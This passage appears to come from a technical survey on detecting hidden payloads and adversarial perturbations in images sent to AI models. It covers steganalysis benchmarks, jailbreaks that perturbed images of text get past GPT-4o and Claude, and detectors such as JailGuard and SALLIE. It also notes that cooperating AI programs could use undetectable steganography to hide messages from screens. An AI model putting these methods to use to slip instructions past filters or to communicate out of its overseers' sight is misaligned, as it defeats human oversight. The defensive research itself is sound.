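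The statistical tests also depend on the sender using replacement. LSB matching raises or lowers values by one at random, so 101 can become 102 and the counts in a pair no longer converge. *Improving embedding efficiency for digital steganography* (2020) ran weighted stego-image analysis on two standard image collections and found that it detected replacement but not matching, whatever the embedding rate.

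## Detecting hiding methods that leave weaker traces

LSB matching stores the same bits as LSB replacement, but it raises and lowers values equally often, which removes the trace that the chi-square, RS and sample pairs tests measure. More careful methods also choose which pixels to change, or write into the rounded numbers that a JPEG stores. Detectors for these methods filter out the picture and analyze the remaining noise, and most are trained on examples. They are very accurate on the hiding methods and pictures they were trained on, but often fail on others.

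### Why LSB matching defeats the pair tests

In LSB matching, the sender leaves a value alone if its last bit already matches the message bit. Otherwise the sender randomly adds or subtracts one, so a 100 that needs a last bit of 1 becomes either 99 or 101. The direction is fixed only for 0, which must go up, and 255, which must go down.

LSB matching smooths the counts of pixel values slightly, but it doesn't equalise the two counts in each pair. At an embedding rate of q, the expected new count of a value is (1 − q/2) times its old count plus q/4 times the old count of each neighbouring value. Suppose a picture has 640, 620, 380 and 360 pixels with the values 99, 100, 101 and 102. If a message fills every pixel, matching leaves about 565 pixels at 100 and 435 at 101, where LSB replacement would leave about 500 of each. The chi-square term for the pair is therefore 8.5 instead of 0.

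RS analysis compares a flip that swaps 100 with 101 and a flip that swaps 99 with 100. Matching makes both kinds of change equally often, so the two surpluses shrink together and no gap opens between them. Weighted stego-image analysis fails for a similar reason. It assumes that any changed odd value came from the even value below it. A 100 that became 101 fits this assumption and adds 1 to the sum, but a 100 that became 99 subtracts 1, so the average stays at zero.

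The recipient reads a message hidden by matching or replacement the same way, by collecting the last bits. Trial extraction therefore still finds a short plain-text instruction if the sender embedded it in order.

### Placing changes where they are hard to predict

Changing a pixel in a clear sky is easier to detect than changing one in foliage, because an analyst can predict the sky pixel from its neighbours. Content-adaptive methods therefore favour changes in complex areas. *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (Wu and Wang, 2025) describes the usual framework, in which changing a pixel has a lower cost in complex areas than in smooth ones, and the sender minimises the expected total cost for a message of a given length.

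If changing a pixel up or down costs ε, the best probability of changing it is

2e^(−λε) / (1 + 2e^(−λε))

where λ is a number that the sender adjusts until the picture holds the whole message. With λ = 2, a foliage pixel with a cost of 1 changes 21% of the time. A sky pixel with a cost of 5 changes about once in 11,000 times.

The well-known methods differ mainly in how they set the penalty for changing each pixel. HUGO (Highly Undetectable Steganography) bases it on how much a change would disturb the statistics of neighbouring pixels. WOW applies filters in several directions and gives a high penalty to any pixel that is predictable in even one of them, so it avoids clean edges, which are abrupt across but smooth along their length. S-UNIWARD adds up the relative changes in the outputs of similar filters.

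These methods also use codes that spread each message bit over several pixels. In a simple version, three pixels have the last bits x, y and z. The first message bit is 1 if x and z differ, and the second is 1 if y and z differ. The sender can then store any two bits by changing at most one of the three pixels. Practical codes do the same over long runs of pixels and concentrate the changes in pixels where they are harder to detect. A screener that extracts the last bits directly gets nonsense, but so would an agent that tried to read them, unless the attacker also supplied the decoding program.

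The cost functions are still improving. Wu and Wang had a language model write cost functions as short programs, scored them against trained detectors and fed the best ones back to the model. They report that the resulting functions made hidden data significantly harder to detect than existing ones did.

### Hiding in JPEG coefficients

JPEG stores each block of 8 × 8 pixels as 64 numbers called coefficients. The encoder divides each one by a step size from a table stored in the file and rounds the result, which turns most of the fine-texture coefficients into 0. A sender typically hides data by changing some of the remaining coefficients by one.

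With a step size of 10, changing a stored 3 to a 4 raises the decoded coefficient from 30 to 40, which shifts the block's pixels by up to 2.5 levels each in a wave pattern. Tests on the last bits of the decoded pixels are useless here because the message isn't stored in those bits. Adaptive methods such as J-UNIWARD and UERD give each coefficient a distortion score for changing it, as their counterparts for lossless images do for pixels.

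#### Lossless images that were once JPEGs

People often save a JPEG as a PNG, and a message hidden in the pixels of such a picture is unusually easy to find. A JPEG decoder can produce only a tiny share of possible pixel blocks, and changing one pixel by one level nearly always creates a block that the decoder could not have produced.

The JPEG-compatibility test first recovers the step sizes by calculating the coefficients of every block and finding the spacing at which they cluster. It then rounds each coefficient to the nearest multiple of its step and decodes the block. For an untouched block, this reproduces the pixels exactly. If a sender has changed one pixel by one level, each coefficient has moved by at most a quarter of a level, so it normally rounds to the same multiple as before. Decoding then gives the original block, which differs from the received block only at the altered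 pixel. The test works equally well on replacement, matching and adaptive hiding in pixels.

The JPEG compatibility test fails on JPEGs saved at the highest quality. Rounding the decoded pixels to whole numbers leaves an error of about 0.3 in each coefficient. This is harmless when the quantization steps are 3 or more, but with steps of 1, about five of the 64 coefficients in a block round to the wrong multiple. Resizing also makes the test fail, and the program has to reproduce the original decoder's colour conversion and rounding. An innocent edit, such as a caption, makes the blocks it covers incompatible, so the screen should look for isolated differences of one level scattered over the picture.

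A reversed form of the test covers JPEG files of very high quality. The program decodes the file without rounding the pixels. If the file has no hidden data, the results lie close to whole numbers, because the camera software started from whole numbers. Changing the coefficients moves the results further from whole numbers. *Breaking ALASKA*, which describes detectors for a steganalysis contest, used this test at quality settings 99 and 100. *Selection-channel-aware reverse JPEG compatibility for highly reliable steganalysis of JPEG Images* (Cogranne, 2020) extended it to account for which coefficients a sender was likely to have changed.

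### Filtering out the picture

That shortcut doesn't work on most pictures, so a detector has to separate tiny changes from the scene. It predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the error, called the noise residual. One standard high-pass filter gives the pixel a weight of −1, its four side neighbours ½ each and its four corner neighbours −¼ each. The weighted sum is the residual, and it is 0 on a flat area, an even slope or a straight horizontal or vertical edge. If a sender raises one pixel by 1, the residual there falls by 1.

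Camera noise also passes through the filter. Noise with a standard deviation of two levels gives residuals with a standard deviation of three levels, which is three times the size of the sender's change. A single residual therefore gives almost no evidence on its own, and the detector has to combine evidence from the whole picture.

The spatial rich model, which Fridrich and Kodovský published in 2012, applies many different filters to an image, rounds the residuals and limits them to a small range, such as −2 to 2. It then counts how often each run of four neighbouring residuals occurs. Five possible values in four positions give 625 combinations for each filter, and after merging mirror-image ones the model has 34,671 measurements. These counts can reveal a hidden message because hiding one makes rare combinations slightly more common.

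A single classifier with so many inputs would learn chance patterns in its training pictures. The usual remedy is an ensemble classifier, a group of simple classifiers that each use a random subset of the measurements and vote on the answer.

Neural networks have largely replaced hand-designed measurements, though the early ones still began with fixed high-pass filters. SRNet, which Wu and Wang call a widely adopted baseline, learns its own filters from pairs of cover and stego pictures. Ordinary image networks average neighbouring pixels early on, which would blur away changes of one level, so SRNet keeps the picture at full resolution in its first layers.

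### The ALASKA contests

Researchers long tested these detectors on pictures from a handful of cameras. According to the organisers of ALASKA, a series of steganalysis contests, the pictures in the older standard set came from eight cameras and were all processed the same way, uncompressed, in greyscale and at one size. In *ALASKA-2*, Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas set out to test detectors on realistic images. The ALASKA#2 collection holds 80,000 pictures from more than 40 cameras, including phones and tablets, with widely varying processing.

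The first contest showed that hidden data is much harder to detect in varied pictures. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, the winning team from Binghamton University missed 25.2% of the stego images, and the runner-up missed 51.6%. At a threshold that caught half of the stego images, the winner flagged 0.71% of the clean ones.

ALASKA#2, held in 2020, measured how well detectors rank stego JPEGs above clean ones when the sender has used one of three adaptive methods. It scored them with a version of AUC that gave double weight to the strictest thresholds, where a detector raises few false alarms but catches less than 40% of the stego images. The contest tested detectors on images from varied cameras and with varied processing, but not on unknown hiding methods, because competitors knew all three methods and had examples of each.

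### SADBench: near-perfect scores on familiar methods

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stego Battlefield*, tested both kinds of variety in a benchmark called SADBench. They ran twelve hiding methods against eight detectors on 7,200 pictures from ALASKA#2 and on DIV2K, a collection of high-quality photographs.

Seven of the methods hide one picture inside another, and the other five hide text. The researchers used 10,000 hateful memes as the hidden pictures and 520 harmful instructions as the hidden text. Nearly all the methods rely on neural networks trained to hide data or read it back, so extracting a payload takes the matching network rather than a few lines of code.

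The detectors were seven neural networks and the rich model with an ensemble classifier. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the rich model and the two best networks when trained and tested on the same hiding method and image set.

| Payload and image set | Rich model | StegNet | SiaStegNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, ALASKA#2 | 0.796 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Pictures, DIV2K | 0.679 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
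| Text, ALASKA#2 | 0.581 | 0.968 | 0.969 |
| Text, DIV2K | 0.597 | 0.964 | 0.967 |

Half of the test pictures carried a payload, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.667. The rich model scored lower than that on text.

Stego pictures that looked good to a person could still be detected. DeepMIH, the best method for hiding pictures, changed colour values by only 1.3 levels on average in ALASKA#2, yet StegNet scored 0.997 against it. SteganoGAN, which hides text, was the hardest method to detect. The best score against it was 0.886 on ALASKA#2 and 0.904 on DIV2K.

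The averages for text slightly overstate how well the networks detect hidden instructions. Two of the five text methods, HiDDeN and RoSteALS, never returned a complete instruction intact, and they were among the easiest to detect. Without them, the average for each of the two best networks on ALASKA#2 falls to about 0.95. CLPSTNet is a more realistic threat because it returned 98.3% of the instructions exactly on ALASKA#2, but StegNet scored 0.982 at detecting it.

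Most detectors were also fast, taking 1.3 to 1.5 milliseconds per image on a single high-end graphics processor, so a service could check 100,000 pictures in about two and a half minutes. Each detector took at most half an hour to train. Sun and colleagues conclude that defenders have a large advantage in computing time, because the hiding method DeepMIH took 153 hours to train. The advantage is much smaller for hidden instructions, since the hiding method CLPSTNet took only 0.7 hours.

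#### Two results that need care

SRNet scored surprisingly badly in SADBench. Its AUC against DeepMIH was 0.50 on both image sets, the same as guessing, while StegNet's was 1.00. StegNet's result shows that DeepMIH leaves a detectable trace, so SRNet probably failed to learn in the short training time.

The rich model's weak results are also in doubt. Mallet and Bas (2026) report that a different classifier, a support vector machine, detected hidden pictures with over 99% accuracy using the same measurements. They also built a detector that separates the picture into statistically independent components and uses only eight numbers, and it was up to 84.6% accurate. The two studies may have used different hiding methods, but SADBench alone isn't enough reason to discard the rich model.

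### What happens with an unfamiliar method

Sun and colleagues then changed one thing at a time between training and testing. The table shows some of the largest drops and one of the better results.

| What changed | Detector | F1 when matched | F1 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover pictures, from ALASKA#2 to DIV2K (hiding method DS) | StegNet | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Cover pictures, from DIV2K to ALASKA#2 (CLPSTNet) | SiaStegNet | 0.98 | 0.03 |
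| Hiding method, from StegFormer to DS | StegNet | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Hiding method, from HiDDeN to CLPSTNet | SiaStegNet | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Hiding method, from CRoSS to HiNet | XuNet | 1.00 | 0.88 |

When they changed the payload type, from pictures to text or the reverse, the average F1 for each detector was between 0.10 and 0.30.

An F1 of 0.01 on a balanced test means that the detector caught at most about one stego picture in 100. If it also flagged few clean pictures, an operator could easily mistake the failure for a lack of stego pictures. The threshold may explain part of the drop, since a detector can still rank stego pictures above clean ones when all its scores have shifted down. Sun and colleagues report only F1 for these tests, so readers can't tell how much a new threshold would help.

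The attackers' tools were less affected by changes in the data. When CLPSTNet was trained on one image set and used on the other, it still recovered 86% or 98% of the instructions exactly, depending on which set it was trained on. Results were worse with new instructions, with no text method recovering more than 49% of a second collection exactly.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding*, independently found the same weakness. They trained six detectors on photographs of faces and tested them on general photographs containing pictures hidden by other methods. Many of the results were at or near 50%, the score expected from guessing.

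Their alternative is a network trained to extract the hidden picture from a stego picture, and to return the input itself when nothing is hidden in it. If the output differs too much from the input, the program reports a payload. This was at least 76.55% accurate against every method they tried and above 98% on a set of 100 high-quality photographs. But it detects only pictures hidden inside other pictures, and 77% accuracy would cause far too many false alarms on a busy service.

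Untrained statistical tools don't solve the problem. *StegGNN* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.56 for StegExpose, the combined pair test from Boehm's comparison, against its own network-made stego images, and cites 0.51 for HiNet. A low StegExpose score mainly shows that a method doesn't use LSB replacement, though researchers often present it as evidence that the method is undetectable. StegNet and SiaStegNet, for example, scored 1.00 against HiNet in SADBench after training on it.

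SADBench doesn't cover classical LSB methods, HUGO-style adaptive hiding or hiding in JPEG coefficients. Its test sets are balanced, so they don't represent a service that receives almost only clean pictures, and its attackers didn't know which detector they faced. The researchers also tested whether payloads survive uploading to social networks, which matters for cleaning.

### Cover-source mismatch

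Cover-source mismatch is a detector's loss of accuracy on pictures from an unfamiliar source. Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne (2024) reviewed 102 papers on it in *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis*. They distinguish it from stego-scheme mismatch, in which the hiding method or embedding rate is unfamiliar.

The problem is severe because a message's trace is much weaker than the differences between sources. Sharpening, noise reduction and compression all change how neighbouring residuals relate, so a detector can mistake one phone's sharpening for a payload. In one experiment that Mallet and colleagues cite, using different cameras raised the error rate from 15% to the level of random guessing. They found that JPEG compression has the largest effect of any processing step, and that later steps generally matter more than earlier ones.

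They measure the damage as regret, which is a detector's error rate on a source minus that of a detector trained on the same source. In their illustration, a detector trained and tested on source X is wrong 20% of the time, and one trained and tested on source Y is wrong 35% of the time. Training on Y and testing on X gives 33% error, a regret of 13 percentage points. Training on X and testing on Y gives 38% error, a regret of 3 points. A defender who looked only at the raw error rates would think the mismatch had harmed the second detector more.

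Training one detector on a broad mixture of sources did best in the review. Defenders have also trained a separate detector for each source, with a program that chooses which one to use for each picture. This works well if the picture's source was in the training data, but the program's errors add to those of the detectors.

#### A newer approach: imitating the unknown source

*Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) describes TADA, a system that makes training pictures resemble those from an unknown source. It needs 500 pictures from that source, but no labels for which ones contain hidden messages. TADA takes raw photographs from another collection and learns a small filter that makes their noise residuals match those of the 500 pictures. The researchers then hide messages in the filtered photographs and train a detector on the result.

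The tests of TADA used pictures by three Flickr users, each of whom used one camera model. The table gives the regret in percentage points. A detector trained on the right source was wrong only 1% to 3% of the time.

| Training pictures | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw photographs with the target's JPEG table | 37 | 30 | 45 |
| Mixture of eight sources | 14 | 7 | 36 |
| Best of eight detectors for each picture | 27 | 0 | 35 |
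| TADA | 7–9 | 6–9 | 24–27 |

The ranges for TADA cover target sets in which none, half or all of the pictures are stego. TADA's main advance is its consistency, since each older approach failed badly on at least one camera. A regret of 24 points on the Canon pictures would still make a detector useless as a screen.

The test conditions were also favourable to TADA. All the target pictures came from one source and shared one JPEG table, and the analyst knew the hiding method. The payload was large, at one bit per non-zero coefficient, not counting the one in each block that sets its average brightness. The filter can't imitate resizing, which many services apply to uploads. TADA would suit a company that receives thousands of scans from the same machine much better than it would suit a public chatbot.

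A simpler idea would suit a public service better. Chaumont (2019), in *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018*, suggests detecting the mismatch between a picture and the detector's training data, then raising an alarm or withholding a decision. The screen can then send unfamiliar pictures for cleaning instead of recording them as safe.

### Theoretical limits

Some hidden messages are undetectable, however well a detector is trained. The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring the security of a hiding method by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between covers and stego files. If the cover source produces a file x with probability P(x), and the hiding method produces it with probability Q(x), the divergence D is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over the covers. Cachin called a method perfectly secure when D is 0, which means the two distributions are identical.

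*Information-Theoretic Bounds for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2022) explains how this limits detection. A detector's hit rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most √(D/2). If D is 0.02, the gap is at most 10 percentage points, so a screen that flags 1% of clean files can catch at most 11% of stego files. More training data or a larger network can't raise that limit. *Style as Cover* (2026) applies the same reasoning to pictures that a network redraws in another style, and the limit holds even for an analyst who knows the original picture.

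#### The square-root law

The amount that a sender can safely hide grows with the square root of the size of the cover. If a one-megapixel picture can hold 1,000 bytes at a given risk of detection, a four-megapixel picture can hold 2,000 bytes at the same risk, so the safe embedding rate, in bytes per pixel, halves.

Evidence of hidden data accumulates across pixels. Hiding m bits in n pixels shifts the statistics of each pixel roughly in proportion to m/n. The divergence per pixel grows with the square of that shift, so the total divergence is proportional to n × (m/n)², or m²/n. To keep the total constant, m can grow only as fast as √n. If an analyst examines 100 similar pictures together, a sender can therefore hide only ten times as much in them as in one.

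The law helps defenders against bulk data theft, but a 142-byte instruction may stay below the limit in any large photograph. The law gives only a proportion, not the number of safe bytes. El-Arsh and colleagues calculated a limit under a simplified model of images and found it small compared with the rates that published hiding methods use. This suggests that the best possible detector would catch those methods at rates that seem safe against today's detectors.

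#### Perfectly secure hiding in generated media

The square-root law applies when the sender doesn't know the exact distribution of covers, and nobody knows it for photographs. The distribution of a generative model's output is known, because the model calculates the probability of each piece before choosing one at random. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt et al., 2023) shows how to use an encrypted message to make those random choices without changing the probabilities.

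Suppose a model is about to choose between A, with probability ¾, and B, with probability ¼. An encrypted message bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the bit is 0, the sender always chooses A. If it is 1, the sender tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B. A then appears ½ + ¼ = ¾ of the time, as it would without a message. A recipient who sees B knows the bit was 1, but one who sees A knows only that 0 is twice as likely as 1 and needs later choices to determine the bit. The divergence between the distributions with and without a message is 0, so no statistical test can detect the message better than guessing.

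The guarantee holds only if the sender and recipient share a secret key and run the same model with the same settings and starting input. The file must also arrive unaltered, and generated media must be normal where it is sent, because the output is indistinguishable only from other output of the same model. As with a scattered LSB message, an outsider attacking a stranger's agent would also have to deliver the key, which a screen can look for. Two cooperating programs that already share a model and a key could meet these conditions far more easily, and a screen that only inspects their files would find nothing.

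## Detecting optimised perturbations and repeated attempts

An optimised perturbation steers a model through small, computed changes to an image's pixels, so it contains no message to extract. Researchers call an image altered this way an adversarial example. Detectors mostly measure how a model reacts to such images. They work well against attackers who don't know about the detector and much worse against those who do.

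### Why the simple measurements miss it

The attacker starts with an ordinary picture and a target output, such as a wrong caption. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can calculate whether raising or lowering each colour value would bring the model's output closer to the target. The attacker moves every value a little in that direction, recalculates and repeats, keeping each value within a fixed distance of the original.

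These coordinated changes add up inside the encoder, whereas the bits of a hidden message mostly cancel out. The attacker calculates the changes for a particular model's weights, and they may have no effect on another model. They often do transfer, though, especially if the attacker computed them against several models at once. The same file can therefore be harmless to one service and harmful to another, and measuring the file alone cannot show which services it would harm.

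The checks described so far detect very little of an optimised perturbation. A PNG's bytes have an entropy close to 8 bits per byte with or without it. If an attacker randomly raises or lowers every pixel of a plain grey area by 8 levels, only about 0.15% of the pixels cross an edge threshold of 100. A change of 8 doesn't alter a value's last bit, and other changes affect odd and even values alike, so the chi-square, RS and sample pairs tests have no trace to measure. The perturbation also contains no text for trial extraction to find.

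A frequency spectrum, which separates broad shading from fine detail, sometimes shows more. Random changes of 8 levels have a variance of 64, spread evenly over all frequencies. In a photograph of clear sky, the finest detail is mostly camera noise, which might have a variance of 4. The perturbation raises that to 68, a seventeenfold increase. Changes of one level raise it only to 5, an increase smaller than the difference in noise between many pairs of cameras.

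A frequency spectrum is most useful for detecting strong noise in plain pictures. Foliage hides even strong noise, and an attacker can choose which frequencies to alter. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) describes attacks that alter spatial frequencies directly, without access to the model's weights.

### Perturbations that make illegible text readable

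Perturbations can also help a written instruction get past a text check. *Reading Between the Pixels* describes how Cisco researchers made images of text hard to read with tiny type, rotation, blur or noise. They then computed a perturbation for each image so that four embedding models, which represent pictures and text as lists of numbers, would give the image numbers similar to those for its text. No colour value changed by more than 32 levels, and the researchers did not need access to the models they attacked.

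They tried this on 50 harmful requests that had worked as typed text on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but failed on both as degraded images, so the success rate for each model started at 0%. After the perturbation, Claude complied with 28% of the heavily blurred requests and 22% of the rotated ones, and GPT-4o complied with 10% and 16%, respectively.

With six-pixel type, the perturbation reduced the number of images GPT-4o couldn't read from 35 to 10 out of 50, but refusals rose from 10 to 28 and only one attack succeeded. The model could now read most of the text, and its safety training led it to refuse most of the requests.

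Cisco warns that such images could look like illegible distortion to an OCR filter while the model reads them. This is plausible, but Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) state in their paper on the same work, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, that they did not test the attack against detectors. They report that each image took about two and a half hours to compute.

The changes may be easier to detect than their effect on a person suggests. The images were black text on a white background, where pixel values can only go down. If a perturbation randomly left each background value at 255 or lowered it to 223, between 3% and 20% of the background pixels would cross the edge threshold, depending on whether the three colours changed together. Real perturbations are not random and do not always reach the limit, so this estimate is only a reason to run the test. The same noise would stand out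 much less on a photograph.

In Cisco's first post on the subject, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues propose embedding distance as a way to flag risky images with little computation. Across twelve type sizes, attacks worked more often when the image's embedding was closer to that of its text, with correlations between distance and success of −0.71 to −0.93. Each correlation compares twelve averages, so it doesn't show that distance can distinguish individual attacks from harmless images. The researchers measured the distance to the attacker's own text, which a screening system wouldn't have. It would have to compare each upload with a library of known instructions, and its false-positive rate on ordinary documents is unknown.

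### Altering the picture and comparing the results

A perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so a small alteration such as light blurring often disrupts it, while an ordinary picture keeps its meaning. Xu, Evans and Qi used this in *Feature Squeezing* (2018) to build an early detector for image classifiers. The detector reduced the number of colour levels or smoothed the picture, ran the classifier on the original and altered versions, and flagged the input if the two predictions differed too much.

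A chat model produces sentences instead of a fixed list of probabilities, so a detector has to compare the meanings of its answers. JailGuard, which Xiaoyu Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes several altered copies of an input and collects the model's answer to each. It converts the answers to embeddings, computes the similarity of every pair, and scales each answer's similarities so that they add up to 1. It then compares the resulting distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

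Suppose two answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to a third. The scaled rows for the first two are (0.48, 0.43, 0.10) and (0.43, 0.48, 0.10), and their divergence is 0.005. The third row is (0.14, 0.14, 0.71), and the divergence from the first row to the third is 0.85. JailGuard flags the input if any divergence exceeds its threshold.

Generating several answers is slow, so *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) runs a faster check first. It makes ten altered copies of the image using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression, and passes them through the vision encoder in one batch. If the encoder's outputs for the copies are similar enough to its output for the original, it treats the image as clean. Only the remaining images go on to a JailGuard-style comparison of answers.

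The researchers tested the detector on three open models, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen3-VL-4B, against three attacks that make a model describe the wrong scene. It caught 91.2% to 99.9% of the attacked pictures and passed 93% to 96% of the clean ones. It needed no examples of attacks, because the researchers set the first threshold using clean pictures, so that 5% of them would fail.

Most of the processor time would go to the 5,000 clean pictures that fail the first check. That check adds about 0.1 seconds per picture, or less than three hours for 100,000 pictures. Generating and comparing answers takes 18.2 seconds per picture, so the 5,000 clean pictures would take another 25 hours.

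This approach can fail when an attacker prepares for the alteration. One of the attackers used random crops while computing the perturbation, so it worked on cropped pictures too. When Kadvil and colleagues used only cropping as a defence, the captions scored 0.359 for similarity to the correct description, compared with 0.360 without any defence. Blurring alone raised the score to 0.707, close to the 0.722 for clean pictures. An attacker could prepare for blurring as well, which is the reason for mixing several alterations. The three attacks were standard ones, not designed to defeat this detector.

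### Inspecting the model's activations

A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute while processing an input. Inputs that contain similar requests in different forms may produce similar activations even when their pixels differ. *SALLIE*, a detector from the software company Intuit, uses this similarity to recognise attacks before the model starts to answer.

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, ran about 45,000 innocent and 20,000 malicious inputs, a mix of typed text and images, through an open model once each. They stored the activations at the last position of each input, where they can reflect everything before it. For a new input, the program finds the most similar stored examples at each layer and calculates the share that are malicious. If 8 of the 11 most similar examples are malicious, that layer's score is 0.73. The program averages the scores over a range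 of layers and flags the input if the average reaches a threshold.

The visual test used 646 attacks and 460 harmless images. The table gives the image results, including those for JailGuard and two commercial models that the researchers asked directly whether each input was an attack.

| Detector | F1 | Jailbreaks missed | Prompt injections missed | Innocent pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
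| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 0.96 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| SALLIE on Gemma-3 | 0.83 | 24% | 32% | 0% |
| JailGuard | 0.64 | 61% | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini as judge | 0.85 | 33% | 23% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 0.54 | 38% | 75% | 0% |

The F1 of 0.96 covers all the image attacks together, not just prompt injections, and the detector wrongly flagged about 50 of the 460 innocent pictures. The researchers chose a threshold that would allow a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% on 1,000 innocent pictures from a single collection, but it flagged 11% of innocent pictures from other collections. In that configuration, five or six malicious neighbours out of 88 were enough to flag a picture.

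A second configuration reused settings chosen jointly on two models and adjusted only the threshold, flagging an input when at least 68% of its neighbours were malicious. It reached an F1 of 0.99 with no false alarms on 460 benign inputs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.8%. The threshold matters as much as the activations. Results also varied by model and by source. On Gemma-3, the detector missed all 140 attacks from one collection of instructions written into pictures, but only 1% of a set of attacks on computer-use agents.

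None of these scores measures how well SALLIE detects optimised perturbations, because the visual attacks in the test were FigStep pictures, prompt injections aimed at computer-use agents, and instructions typeset as images. The test may disadvantage JailGuard, because slightly blurring a legible instruction doesn't change what the model reads. JailGuard also ran with its original thresholds, while SALLIE's came from the researchers' own validation data.

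JailGuard took about 12.9 seconds to generate its eight answers per input, while part of SALLIE's visual processing took up to 2 seconds. SALLIE needs access to a model's activations, so the customer of a hosted model would have to run a separate open model as a guard. Azov and colleagues did not test this setup. Such a guard could also miss a perturbation computed for the hosted model, since the perturbation may leave the guard's activations unchanged.

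### Training a classifier on attacked pictures

Another approach is to generate many adversarial examples and train a small classifier to tell them from clean pictures. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, applied it to CLIP-style models, which score how well a picture matches a piece of text. They scored each picture against 70 general descriptions of things like animals, vehicles and food. They then calculated 43 measurements from the scores, including how evenly the matches were spread over the categories and how much the matches changed when they shifted or blurred the picture slightly.

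The classifier's AUC was between 0.91 and nearly 1.00 on the attack it was trained on, and between 0.90 and 0.998 on four other attacks. The changes under shifting and blurring helped most. In a test on one model and one attack, adding them to the basic category measurements raised the share of attacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate from 74% to 88%. The idea behind Feature Squeezing is therefore still useful as one input among many.

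When the researchers optimised the attacks against the detector as well as the model, the detector's average AUC fell to 0.793 on one image set and 0.838 on another. If the scores for clean and attacked pictures followed normal distributions of equal spread, the detector would catch only about 12% to 18% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Four older detectors did worse under the same conditions, averaging 0.65 to 0.75. The results may not carry over to chat assistants, because the pictures were small, some only 32 × 32 pixels, and the models only matched pictures to labels.

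### What happens when the attacker knows the detector

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-examined ten detectors from seven papers. Six were significantly less effective than researchers had believed, even against a strong attack that ignored the detector. When the attack took the detector into account, five of the ten added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

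One detector was a second neural network trained to distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary pictures. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. On small colour photographs, it caught 70% of attacks but also flagged 40% of the clean images.

To defeat the detector, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single function with one extra label, "attack". They calculated that label's score by adding one to the detector's output and multiplying the result by the classifier's highest score. If the highest score is 10 and the detector's output is 0.5, the "attack" label scores 15, so the input is labelled an attack. If the output is −0.2, the "attack" label scores only 8, and the input keeps its ordinary label. An existing attack aimed at any ordinary label in the merged function therefore has to fool both the classifier and the detector.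 It succeeded every time, with changes about 10% larger than before on digits and less than 5% larger on photographs.

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) later explained why detection is so hard. A detector either labels a picture or rejects it, and it is robust at a distance ε if it never mislabels a picture within ε of a clean one that it labels correctly. Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector robust at ε could build a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and has no option to reject.

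The construction runs the detector on a picture that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2. If the detector gives a label, the construction uses it. If the detector rejects the picture, the construction searches everything within ε/2 of it for a picture that the detector accepts, and uses that label. Any picture found this way is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean original, so its label must be right. The search always succeeds because the clean original, which the detector accepts, is within range.

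Nobody could run this search in practice, but it needs no more training data than the detector did, and the known obstacles to robust classification seem to come more from data than from computing power. So anyone who claims to handle 90% of pictures at a distance of 8 levels with a detector is in effect claiming 90% accuracy at 4 levels without one. The best classifiers at the time reached about 79% on the standard test of small photographs. When Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. By then, later attacks had completely broken many of them.

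Detectors can still be useful despite the proof, which concerns classifiers with fixed labels and attackers who may use any change within the limit. They can catch people who reuse published attacks and force others to work harder. However, a near-perfect score that is claimed to hold against every small perturbation should be treated as a probable testing error until attackers have tried to break that particular detector.

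### Linking inputs to each other

Tramèr's result applies to detectors that classify each picture on its own. A service can also compare uploads with one another and with known attacks, which doesn't require deciding whether any single picture looks adversarial.

A common perceptual hash shrinks the picture to a grey grid nine cells wide and eight high, then records whether each cell's right-hand neighbour is brighter, which gives 64 bits. The hashes of copies of one picture differ in a few bits, while those of unrelated pictures differ in about half. Chen, Gan and Yu (2024) note in their survey, *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia*, that hashes that tolerate small changes better are generally worse at telling different pictures apart, so the number of bits allowed to differ is a compromise.

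A perturbation barely changes a picture's perceptual hash. When a 1024 × 1024 picture shrinks to 72 cells, each cell averages about 14,600 pixels, and random changes of 8 levels shift that average by less than 0.1. This makes it easy to recognise an attack picture that someone has recompressed and reposted. It also means that a perturbed copy of a popular photograph has almost the same hash as the original, so blocking one by its hash blocks the other. A match should lead to a closer comparison between the upload and the stored file.

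An attacker without access to a model's weights can send a picture, observe the answer, change the picture slightly and try again, often thousands of times. In a related attack on Gemini, Zeeshan and Satti adjusted images according to the model's responses. Each upload may look harmless on its own, but the series of near-copies is evidence of repeated attempts.

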